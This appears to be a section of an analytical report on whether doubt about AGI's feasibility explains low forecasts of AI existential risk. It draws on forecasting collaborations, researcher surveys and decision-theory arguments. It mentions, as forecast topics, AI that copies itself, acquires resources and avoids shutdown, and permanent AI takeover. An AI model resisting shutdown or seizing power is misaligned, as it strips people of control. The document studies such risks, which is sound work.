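Trying to build AGI could lead to a catastrophe even if the attempt fails. Governments act on what they believe about their rivals, and they can be wrong. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq largely over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq did not have. A government that expected a rival to gain overwhelming power from AGI might likewise attack the rival's data centers, even if the research could not have worked.

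Let p be the probability a government gives to its rival's success, L the loss it expects if the rival succeeds, and W the loss it expects from a war that would prevent this. On a simple calculation, the government attacks if p × L is greater than W. If it thinks domination by the rival would be ten times as bad as the war, it attacks once p exceeds 10%. This calculation does not include the true probability that AGI is feasible. President Trump's remark that whoever wins superintelligence wins suggests that at least one government does not set p at zero.

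Suppose, for illustration, that the race to AGI has a 2% chance of causing a nuclear war and that such a war has a 5% chance of being an existential catastrophe. The race then adds a risk of 0.1%. A skeptic who gives AGI a 1% chance and accepts Carlsmith's conditional risk puts the risk from AGI itself at 0.08%, slightly less than the risk from the race. If the war does not count as a catastrophe caused by AI, the total-probability formula leaves it out unless the skeptic widens the definition of C.

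Competition also makes weaker systems more dangerous. Grey and Segerie list race dynamics among the factors that amplify every other AI risk, because they push developers to deploy systems before testing them adequately. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, rivalry between the American and Chinese blocs damages world trade before the blackouts begin. The extra emissions that worry Hattiangadi and colleagues will also harm people whether or not anyone builds AGI.

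Feasibility skeptics could reduce some of these dangers by persuading governments that AGI is impossible. A government that believed this would have no reason to race for AGI or to attack a rival over it. But if the skeptics were wrong, that government would have made no preparations for AGI.

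## Whether feasibility is what forecasters disagree about

If doubts that anyone will build AGI explained low estimates of AI risk, people with low estimates of the overall risk would also give AGI a low probability, and people who agreed about AGI would roughly agree about the risk. Carlsmith's reviewers did not fit this pattern, but there were only a dozen of them. Two forecasting projects that finished in May 2023 are a better test, and several polls of AI researchers provide further evidence.

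### Skeptics who expect powerful AI

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds, to find out why thoughtful people disagree about AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

The Institute recruited eleven skeptics from an earlier forecasting tournament, where each had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Nine of them were superforecasters. The other eleven participants, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the Institute expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and met in pairs on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median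 concerned participant spent 31.

These were the median forecasts:

| Forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Someone develops powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 but is not widely deployed | 20.4% | 4% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| World economy grows by over 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |

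"Powerful AI" means AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, which is close to most definitions of AGI. It would count as developed once more than 60% of a panel of American economists agreed that AI had reached this level. The skeptics thought this slightly more likely to happen than the concerned group did.

If all the risk depends on powerful AI, dividing the first row by the second gives a conditional risk of 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned group. If the concerned group adopted the skeptics' 90% probability of powerful AI, its overall estimate would rise from 20% to 20.5%. These figures are approximate because the two medians may come from different people, but no plausible correction would allow a two-point difference over whether powerful AI is built to explain such a large gap in risk estimates.

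The skeptics did think powerful AI was more likely to go largely unused than the concerned group did, because of its cost or because people decided against it. Subtracting the third row from the second gives roughly a 70% chance of widely deployed powerful AI for the skeptics and 84% for the concerned group. These figures differ by a factor of 1.2, while the two groups' estimates of existential risk differ by a factor of more than 160.

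Most of the disagreement was about what AI itself would do. The concerned group put the chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 at 12%, and the skeptics put it at 0.02%. For extinction as an unintended effect, the figures were 3% and 0.01%. The groups were much closer on extinction through human misuse of AI, at 0.5% and 0.03%.

Skeptics argued that an AI could have any of a vast number of goals, and that killing everyone would serve few of them. They also thought that AI trained on human data would probably pick up human values, and that deception and violence have drawbacks even for a machine. Concerned participants replied that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to take resources people depend on, and that someone would eventually build a system with a goal that had no natural limit. In this report's terms, most of these skeptics are danger skeptics.

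The eight weeks of argument changed little. The skeptics' median had started at 0.10% and the concerned group's at 25%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to governments and the public taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

### A higher threshold

The Institute also asked when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median skeptic answered 2450 and the median concerned participant 2045. Three of the eleven skeptics answered "never", which suggests they thought it had less than a 50% chance of ever happening.

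The skeptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long wait after the arrival of powerful AI. A machine that does 95% of cognitive work may still need people for important tasks in the remaining 5%. Robots may lag far behind, because physical skills that people find easy are hard for machines. Training data may run out. Some also thought that an AI able to cause extinction would require fundamental breakthroughs, and one said he did not believe superintelligence was inevitable by 2100.

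These doubts are about the feasibility of something well beyond AGI. What kind of skeptics these people are depends on what B stands for, as with Chalmers's step from AI to superintelligence.

A rough calculation shows how much of the disagreement this could explain. If AI can cause an existential catastrophe only by displacing humans in this sense, the concerned group's estimate of 20% implies a conditional risk of at least 20%. Skeptics who accepted that conditional risk could arrive at their estimate of 0.12% only by giving displacement by 2100 a chance of at most 0.6%. Someone whose median date is 2450 might believe that. But if the skeptics gave displacement by 2100 a 10% chance, their conditional risk would be 1.2%, and the concerned group's would still be more than 16 times as high.

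The date is also an imprecise measure of what AI will be able to do. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this point in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg and colleagues, 2024). He asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people deferred to AI advisers that faithfully served their interests, or if people gradually turned themselves into AIs. Two forecasters who agree about the technology could give very different dates because they answer these questions differently.

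Greenblatt also thought the focus on extinction could mislead, since he considered extinction perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. The Institute counted only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years as an existential catastrophe. That definition excludes a permanent AI takeover that leaves billions of people alive in a working economy, although such a takeover could drastically reduce humanity's prospects.

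When the Institute asked about a broader set of bad outcomes, the groups came much closer. The set included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in how people rate their own lives:

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Skeptics | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

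The columns don't add up because each figure is a separate median. Still, the skeptics expected nearly as much total harm as the other group, with most of it coming after 2100. One said his view would be "substantially different if we were talking about the 22nd, 23rd, or 24th century", partly because he expected advanced AI to take longer to arrive. So the groups do disagree about timing, but expecting the danger two centuries later doesn't imply thinking AGI is impossible.

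Other answers confirm that feasibility somewhat affects the skeptics' estimates. If corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level or below by 2030, the median skeptic would halve their estimate of the risk to 0.05%. The most useful test the participants found was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance but said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues use one pair of opponents as typical, and learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between that pair's estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

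Economic growth was a much poorer test, even though every concerned participant gave growth above 15% a higher chance than any skeptic did. Ten of the 22 participants said that such growth would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Some took rapid growth as a sign that dangerous AI was coming, and others as a sign that people could control powerful AI.

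### How far eleven skeptics can be trusted to represent the rest

The Institute chose participants for their views on AI risk, so the size of the gap between the groups doesn't show how common either view is. It did not choose them for their views on powerful AI, so their agreement on that subject is more informative. But it wanted skeptics who had given good reasons and were willing to collaborate, which may have left out people who regard AGI as a fantasy and don't want to spend 80 hours discussing it.

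The median can also hide a minority who disagree. In a group of eleven, a median of 90% means only that at least six people answered 90% or more. The other five could have put the chance of powerful AI near zero without changing the median.

Nobody knows how accurate either group is over such a long period. Most of the evidence that superforecasters predict well comes from questions that resolve within two years. In the tournament from which the Institute recruited the skeptics, superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. That result suggests that superforecasters may underestimate what AI will be able to do, although it doesn't show whether they underestimate the danger.

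That tournament, held in 2022, had many more participants and found a smaller gap. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters at 0.38%. The article lists the agreement on powerful AI beside these numbers, but that agreement was among the 22 people in the later project.

### Superforecasts of Carlsmith's premises

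The forecasting company Good Judgment tested the assumption differently, by asking superforecasters for the probability of each of Carlsmith's six premises. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters answered separately, including ten whom the company classed as AI experts. They then challenged one another's reasoning on a shared platform, where others joined them, and everyone could revise their answers in May 2023.

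The last column of the table shows what happens to Carlsmith's 5.1% if one of his figures at a time is replaced by the superforecasters' final median:

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith's total with this figure replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 80% | 6.3% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 5.8% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 7.4% |
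| 4. Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 2.0% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.2% |

The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems would be feasible, that people would want them and that safe ones would be harder to build than unsafe ones. Combining their probabilities for these three premises with his for the other three gives a risk of 10.3%, twice his estimate, while the reverse combination gives 0.1%.

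The superforecasters' median estimate of the overall risk was 1%, well below Carlsmith's, for reasons that don't involve doubt that the technology will work. They expected people to limit the damage from misaligned systems and, failing that, to avoid permanent disempowerment. The median superforecaster also thought that permanent disempowerment would more likely than not fall short of an existential catastrophe.

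The six medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% that the superforecasters gave directly. Medians of separate questions don't necessarily multiply to the median of the total, and some people probably also distrusted the product, as Kokotajlo did. Whichever figure is used, doubt about feasibility explains none of the difference from Carlsmith's estimate.

Unlike the medians, the individual answers from September 2022 allow a comparison between superforecasters who doubted feasibility and those who did not. Estimates for the first premise ranged from 5% to 91.5%. The seven people who put it at 35% or lower all put the overall risk at 0.5% or less. The other fourteen put feasibility at 60% or higher, and of these, five put the overall risk between 5% and 15%, eight put it below 1%, and one answered "20% or around 0%".

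So doubt about feasibility did go with a low estimate of the risk, as the common assumption predicts, but most people with low estimates thought APS systems were likely to be feasible. The seven doubters also thought the risk would be low if APS systems were feasible. Dividing each one's overall risk by their figure for feasibility gives a conditional risk of about 3% at most. Convincing them that APS systems were certain to be feasible would still leave their estimates below Carlsmith's. By contrast, Wallace doubted feasibility but had an implied conditional risk of 20%.

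Carlsmith said he had not moved far toward the superforecasters' numbers. Their written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their forecasts of events decades away.

### How 40% can stand beside 80%

Good Judgment also asked when AGI would exist. The final median probabilities were 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. The 2070 figure is half the 80% that the superforecasters gave for APS systems being feasible by that year, but the estimates are compatible for two reasons.

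AGI has to meet a stricter standard than an APS system. The AGI question also asks whether the system will exist, while the premise requires only that people *could* build it at an acceptable cost. To use invented numbers, someone might think that APS systems have an 80% chance of being feasible by 2070, that AGI has a 60% chance of being feasible if they are, and that AGI has an 85% chance of being built if it is feasible. Multiplied together, these give about a 41% chance that AGI is built.

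Both feasibility skeptics and their opponents can accurately cite superforecasters, who gave AGI less than an even chance by 2070 but gave dangerous AI an 80% chance of being feasible by then. The two figures are not interchangeable in a calculation of risk.

The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of catastrophe from loss of control by 2200 if AGI exists by 2070. Multiplying this by their 40% chance of AGI by 2070 gives 2.4%, more than the 1% they gave for Carlsmith's argument. The two figures are also consistent, because the 2.4% covers 130 more years and does not require all six of his premises to be true.

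Their 60% for AGI by 2100 is also well below the 90% that the Institute's skeptics gave for powerful AI by the same date. Both groups were mostly or wholly superforecasters, and both answered in spring 2023. Differences in definition and selection presumably explain much of the gap, which makes any single figure for feasibility hard to rely on. The conclusion about the Institute's skeptics still holds, because if they had given powerful AI only a 60% chance, their implied conditional risk would have been 0.2% instead of 0.13%.

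### What the wording assumes

In many surveys, the condition that AGI is built is hidden or easy to overlook. One question in the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, by the research group AI Impacts, told respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point and asked how good or bad its long-run effects would be. AI Impacts uses the term for AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median probability for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was 5%, and the mean was 14%.

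Other questions omitted the assumption. Respondents again gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. They gave a median of 10% for the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control future advanced AI.

If the outcomes were identical and all the risk came from high-level machine intelligence, dividing the second 5% by the first would give the probability that such AI will exist, which would be 100%. This does not show that the researchers were certain it will exist. The 10% is for a narrower event than the second 5%, so it should be lower, but it is twice as high. Different random subsets of researchers answered those two questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but differences this large from wording or sampling could easily hide an effect of doubt about feasibility.

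People can also add the condition when they report a survey's results. In November 2026, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW, Washington State's public affairs network, that the median researcher in these surveys put the chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it" at about 10% (*The AI Regulation Debate*, 2026). The survey question did not include that condition, so respondents who thought that people might stop building AI, or fail to build it, would already have lowered their answers. If they gave advanced AI an 80% chance of being built, the conditional figure would be 12.5%. Scher's version also counts permanent disempowerment as death, an error that overstates the risk rather than understating it.

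Questions about dates create a similar difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median year for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel gave that assumption an 80% chance, so the experts' median implies a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%). A headline saying that experts expect AGI by 2050 would therefore wrongly suggest that they think it more likely than not. The Institute also set a demanding standard for AGI, which had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

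AI Impacts has asked some respondents for the year by which AI will have a given probability of reaching a milestone, and others for the probability that it will do so by a given year. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible can answer the second question with zero, but has no year to give for the first.

The wording of the milestone makes an even larger difference. The combined forecasts in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every *occupation* until 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify. Respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, so these forecasts are closer to Carlsmith's first premise than to P(B).

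Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey may have been disproportionately worried about AI. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead researcher replies that people underestimate the survey's robustness because of misunderstandings. A bias toward worried respondents would inflate the risk estimates. It could also inflate the feasibility estimates, because people who think AGI is far-fetched may ignore a questionnaire about it.

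### Doubts about current methods

Polls that find widespread skepticism about AGI often concern a particular method. In 2025, a panel of 24 researchers assembled by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, reported on the future of the field. A survey of 475 people accompanied the report. According to the news site The Decoder, 67% of them worked mainly in academia and 53% were in North America. The survey's best-known result is that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*).

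Barfield, who covered the survey for the news agency AFP, wrote that the belief that current techniques will lead to AGI fuels predictions of human extinction. The survey weakens predictions that rest on those techniques alone. But it doesn't rule out that researchers will find other techniques, so a respondent could give the majority answer and still consistently put the chance of AGI by 2060 at 95%.

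Stuart Russell, who helped organize the AAAI report, says in Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* that the gains from scaling had been incremental and expensive since soon after GPT-4's release. But he is also one of the best-known advocates of preparing for the dangers of AGI. The survey predates most of the recent progress that METR and others have measured, so some respondents may have changed their minds.

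A more recent poll suggests that many researchers still expect to need a breakthrough, and that some expect one soon. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research, between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives these answers about AGI, which the poll defined as a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person:

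| Answer | Share |
| --- | --- |
| AGI already exists | 22.3% |
| It could appear within two years | 24.3% |
| It will take three to five years | 19.4% |
| Nobody can build it | 3.9% |
| It requires a fundamental breakthrough | 52.4% |
| Current methods are sufficient | 19.4% |
| Current methods might be sufficient | 26.2% |

The first three answers total 66%. Since 52.4% said that AGI requires a breakthrough, at least 18% must have said this and also given one of those three answers. These people doubt that today's methods are enough, but they think AGI is near or already here. A researcher's view of current methods is therefore a poor guide to their P(B), even over five years.

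Belief that AGI is impossible also doesn't explain why many respondents saw little risk. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave a catastrophe caused by AI this century a probability of at least 10%. The rest, well over half, gave a lower figure or no figure. Only four of the 103 respondents said that nobody can build AGI, so they make up at most a small part of that group.

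More respondents also chose misuse as the greatest risk of the next ten years (37.9%) than chose AI pursuing goals its designers did not intend (20.4%). In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. That matches the Cybernews results, where 39.2% favored slowing down and 15.7% favored a temporary halt.

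Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad outlooks, one that treats AI as a controllable tool and another that treats it as an uncontrollable agent. These outlooks differ on what advanced AI will be like, not on whether it will exist. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Unfamiliarity may make people complacent, but people who find the subject unconvincing also have less reason to read about it.

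### The skeptics whom nobody asked

Together, these studies are strong evidence against the assumption that doubt that AGI is feasible explains most doubt about AI risk, at least among forecasters and AI researchers. The evidence is weaker for AI much more capable than people, where the skeptics' long timelines may explain a substantial part of the disagreement. It is weaker still for people outside these groups.

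Each project recruited people who were unlikely to think AGI impossible. Superforecasters earn the title by predicting events within a year or two, and they may carry their habit of avoiding extreme probabilities on such questions over to those where someone claims to have a proof. AI Impacts recruits researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, many of whom have based their careers on the idea that machines can become more intelligent. The philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists who have argued that nobody can build AGI, such as Landgrebe and Smith or van Rooij and colleagues, mostly work elsewhere.

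It is unclear how common their view is. The 3.9% in the Cybernews poll represents four people. Tech Brew (2025) reported another survey of researchers, in which 51% agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI, 24% disagreed and the rest were neutral. But someone who thinks AGI is feasible could still disagree, either because they expect governments to ban it or because they consider it 90% likely rather than inevitable. The question also gave no date, which makes the answers harder to interpret.

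Anyone surveying these skeptics would have to ask them about the danger separately. Landgrebe and Smith tell readers to relax because AGI is impossible, which does not show how dangerous they think it would be if they were wrong. Some skeptics would refuse to answer because they think a question about the consequences of an impossible machine has no sensible answer. A pollster could still find out whether they are danger skeptics as well by asking about systems that beat the best humans at hacking, persuasion and military planning, since an argument against human-like minds need not rule those out.

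## How certain a skeptic must be for the risk to be ignored

People who think AGI is impossible rarely appear in the surveys, but governments and companies still have to decide how much weight to give their view. Someone who accepts a proof that nobody can build AGI may put P(B) at zero and conclude that its dangers need no attention. That follows only if they are certain the proof contains no mistake.

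### The chance that the proof is wrong

When experts calculate that a disaster is very unlikely, their figure holds only if their argument is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) pointed out in *Probing the Improbable*. No argument can fully allow for its own mistakes, so anyone who relies on it has to add that possibility afterwards. For AGI, the sum is:

P(B) = P(B|sound) × P(sound) + P(B|flawed) × P(flawed)

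"Sound" means that the argument against AGI is correct, and "flawed" means that it contains a mistake serious enough to undermine its conclusion. If the argument is an impossibility proof, P(B|sound) is zero, and so is the first product. Someone who is 95% sure of such a proof, and who would otherwise give AGI a 50% chance, is left with a P(B) of 5% × 50%, or 2.5%. Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* imply a conditional risk of 20%, which makes the overall risk 0.5%, or one in 200. This figure excludes catastrophes from weaker systems, which the proof does not address.

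The table keeps the 50% and the 20% and changes only the confidence in the proof:

| Confidence in the proof | P(B) | Overall risk from AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 2.5% | 1 in 200 |
| 99% | 0.5% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.05% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 99.9999% | 0.00005% | 1 in 10 million |

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) suggests the level in the last row, one in ten million, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. He takes it from commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per ten million flights. A rate per flight is an odd standard for a risk spread over a century. But Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that a large asteroid impact has a chance of about one in a billion per year, or one in ten million per century, and governments spend large sums assessing that risk. The skeptic's 0.5% is 50,000 times Price's limit.

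Few arguments deserve 99.9999% confidence. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious error is probably higher. Studies suggest that hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases, even though such mistakes can kill.

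Besides containing mistakes in calculation, an argument may also rest on a wrong background theory. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. Or the theory may be right but the model too narrow. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Guerzhoy raises this last kind of objection to the theorem about learning human behavior, arguing that the mathematics may be correct but does not describe how people behave.

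Even 95% confidence is generous for an argument that other specialists reject. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observe in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, both pioneers of modern AI, disagree so sharply about its dangers that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong.

A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. With two independent proofs, each 95% likely to be sound, the chance that both fail is 0.25%, and the overall risk falls to one in 4,000. The physicists who assessed whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, could create a dangerous black hole gave three arguments in sequence, each covering cases where the previous one might fail. The arguments against AGI's feasibility overlap much more. Landgrebe and Smith, like van Rooij and colleagues, reason from the difficulty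 of reproducing human cognition, so both arguments would fail if a machine became generally intelligent without reproducing it.

A skeptic may also dispute the 50%, which should be their estimate of the chance that AGI is built, setting the proof aside. They may have other reasons to doubt that anyone will build it, such as its cost. If their estimate is then 10%, P(B) is 0.5% and the overall risk is one in 1,000.

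The same correction lowers very high estimates, though it matters little for middling ones. Someone who is 90% sure of an argument that superintelligence would be 99% likely to kill everyone, and who would estimate 20% if that argument were wrong, should put the conditional risk at 91%.

### When the correction inflates a far-fetched danger

Ord and colleagues give the example of a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is, the corrected estimate is about one in a million, a thousand times higher. Critics object that this reasoning might forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world.

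Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the expected losses balance. The philosopher Dylan Balfour disputes this kind of reply in his dialogue *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*. A man choosing between two grocery shops learns that if he drives to one of them, he might collide with an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. He invents an equally absurd danger for the other shop, but he has no reason to think the two probabilities are exactly equal, and someone who maximizes expected value must act on the smallest difference. Balfour is right that we can't assume exact equality, but in practice nobody can tell which shop is safer, whereas building AGI clearly carries a greater risk of an AGI catastrophe than not building it.

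The correction exaggerates a danger when someone chooses P(B|flawed) out of ignorance rather than from evidence. If a physicist found a mistake in one proof that perpetual motion is impossible, the chance of building such a machine would still be tiny, because the rest of physics and centuries of failed attempts also count against it. But if a proof that AGI is impossible failed, we would still know from human brains that general intelligence can exist, and companies are making rapid progress on some of the abilities involved. These are reasons to give AGI a substantial chance, though not necessarily 50%.

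The LHC is a harder case. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^-40 that a black hole made there would cause a disaster. No argument about a new experiment is reliable enough to support that number, and nobody knew how likely a disaster was if the argument was flawed. Ord and colleagues calculated that, if the argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15% to keep expected deaths below 1,000. They thought it too bold to assume it was that low without a further argument. But someone who saw no positive evidence of danger could reasonably have thought 0.15% far too high an estimate of that chance.

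Their method also applies to their own paper. They note that even if the paper is 90% likely to be wrong, the one-in-a-billion estimate should still rise about a hundredfold, to one in ten million.

### Who has to prove what

Cappelen and colleagues use a short calculation to support their charge that skeptics are unreasonably confident. If someone gives the technical and cultural plateaus together at most an 80% chance of stopping extremely powerful AI, at least a 20% chance remains that it will arrive. To keep the chance of destruction below 5%, they then need at least 75% confidence that alignment or oversight will work.

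That is less demanding than it sounds. Carlsmith, who worries about AI, gave estimates that imply a conditional risk of 7.9%, or about 92% confidence in survival, though over a much shorter period. A feasibility skeptic who gives the plateaus a 95% chance puts the risk at 5% or less, even with no confidence in alignment or oversight. Critics can call this skeptic overconfident only about the 95%. That objection is strong over the few thousand years that Cappelen and colleagues consider, but much weaker over the next fifty.

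They also say that their focus on survival puts the burden of proof on skeptics, who must explain how humanity will survive instead of just criticizing stories of destruction. This is fair in one way, because a prediction that AI will stall is also a forecast, and the person who makes it should give reasons.

People can demand a survival story for any danger. We would survive an alien invasion if no aliens were within reach, if they never found us, if they were friendly or if we defeated them, and a clever critic could doubt each of these stories. Most people dismiss the invasion because nothing suggests that one is coming, and they are right to do so without settling which story is true. Someone who warns of a danger has to provide some evidence before asking others to explain how they will escape it. Cappelen and colleagues do provide evidence, including the effect of more computing power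 on AI's abilities and the money going into research, and it supports their conclusion regardless of who bears the burden of proof.

Price bases the shift on the consequences of mistakes. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Wrongly dismissing an existential risk could mean losing everything, so Price concludes that the bar for dismissing one should be exceedingly high. He accuses the editors of *Nature* of recklessness for dismissing such concerns in 2023 as "fearmongering narratives".

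A burden of this kind affects what people should do without changing the probabilities. A juror who thinks a defendant is 80% likely to be guilty should vote to acquit, but should not conclude that the defendant is probably innocent. In the same way, the size of the possible loss is no reason for a skeptic to raise an estimate from 0.5% to 5%, though it can show that 0.5% is enough to justify some precautions.

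Which precautions the risk justifies depends on how much harm they would do. A doctor will order a blood test on a slight suspicion of heart disease, but needs much more evidence before opening the patient's chest. Price's argument therefore works well against refusing to study the risk at all, which is the attitude he criticizes. It gives weaker support to a worldwide halt to AI research, because an unnecessary halt would do great harm, and its supporters would have to show that the danger outweighs that harm.

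### Pascal's mugging

Some critics say that acting on a small chance of an enormous loss lets anyone with a frightening enough story control our decisions. They compare it to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky named and Bostrom (2009) turned into a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal answers that the larger the promised sum, the less he believes it. The mugger then claims to have magic powers, and Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion.

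The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. At Pascal's stated odds of 1 in 10 quadrillion, the expected gain is 100 days. Pascal is committed to maximizing expected value, so he hands over the wallet. Naming a smaller probability would not have helped him unless it was zero, because the mugger sets the reward after hearing it.

One response is to ignore very small probabilities when making decisions. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) examines this policy, called probability discounting, and illustrates what can happen without it. In the paper's story, Satan offers to toss a coin every fifty years. Heads would create an unimaginable number of happy planets, and tails would mean fifty years of torture for everyone on Earth. The coin is so biased that it will almost certainly never land heads, yet people who maximize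 expected value would accept all 20 million offers.

Discounting small probabilities can make someone vulnerable to a money pump, a series of choices that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Kosonen considers one version of this problem a difficult challenge. Small probabilities can also add up, so Pruss (2022) suggests applying discounting to whole policies instead of single decisions. A risk of 0.5% per century is about 0.005% per year, so a government that ignored every annual risk below 0.01% would ignore this one every year of the century.

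The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson rejects discounting small probabilities. His paper *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) argues that a chance of a large enough good, however tiny the chance, is better than any modest good that is certain. Suppose $2,000 could either save one person from malaria for certain or fund speculative research with a minute chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. On his view, the research can be the better choice. He admits that this is counterintuitive but argues that the alternatives are worse.

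One of his arguments uses a series of trades. Most people would accept a slightly smaller chance of winning for a vastly larger prize. If each trade cuts the chance by 1%, about 2,750 trades reduce certainty to a one-in-a-trillion chance, so anyone who rejects the final gamble must have refused some trade that looked attractive. Tarsney (2023) adds in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that rejecting such gambles completely conflicts with three plausible principles, including that preferences should not run in a circle and that any outcome could be better or worse. Kosonen concludes from these puzzles that we must give up some principle of rationality that seems compelling.

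We can decide about a 0.5% risk without settling this dispute. The French naturalist Buffon, an early advocate of discounting small probabilities, set the threshold at one in 10,000, and 0.5% is fifty times that. In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen argues that even people who treat very small probabilities as zero should give great weight to the far future. Price argues more simply that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny.

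Counting only people alive today shows the difference. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion of them, a 0.5% risk would mean 40 million expected deaths, and a one in a trillion risk would mean 0.008. The second figure becomes alarming only if someone adds an enormous number of future people, as the mugger adds happy days. Balfour's dialogue shows how easily this can go wrong. His mugger claims that buying him a £2 pint will save humanity from a plague. His victim gives this a one in a quadrillion chance, but ten quadrillion people might live in the future, so the pint would save ten expected lives.

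The feeling that 0.5% is close enough to zero is also poor evidence that the risk can be ignored. Wilkinson cites an experiment in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss, and another in which many people thought that an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

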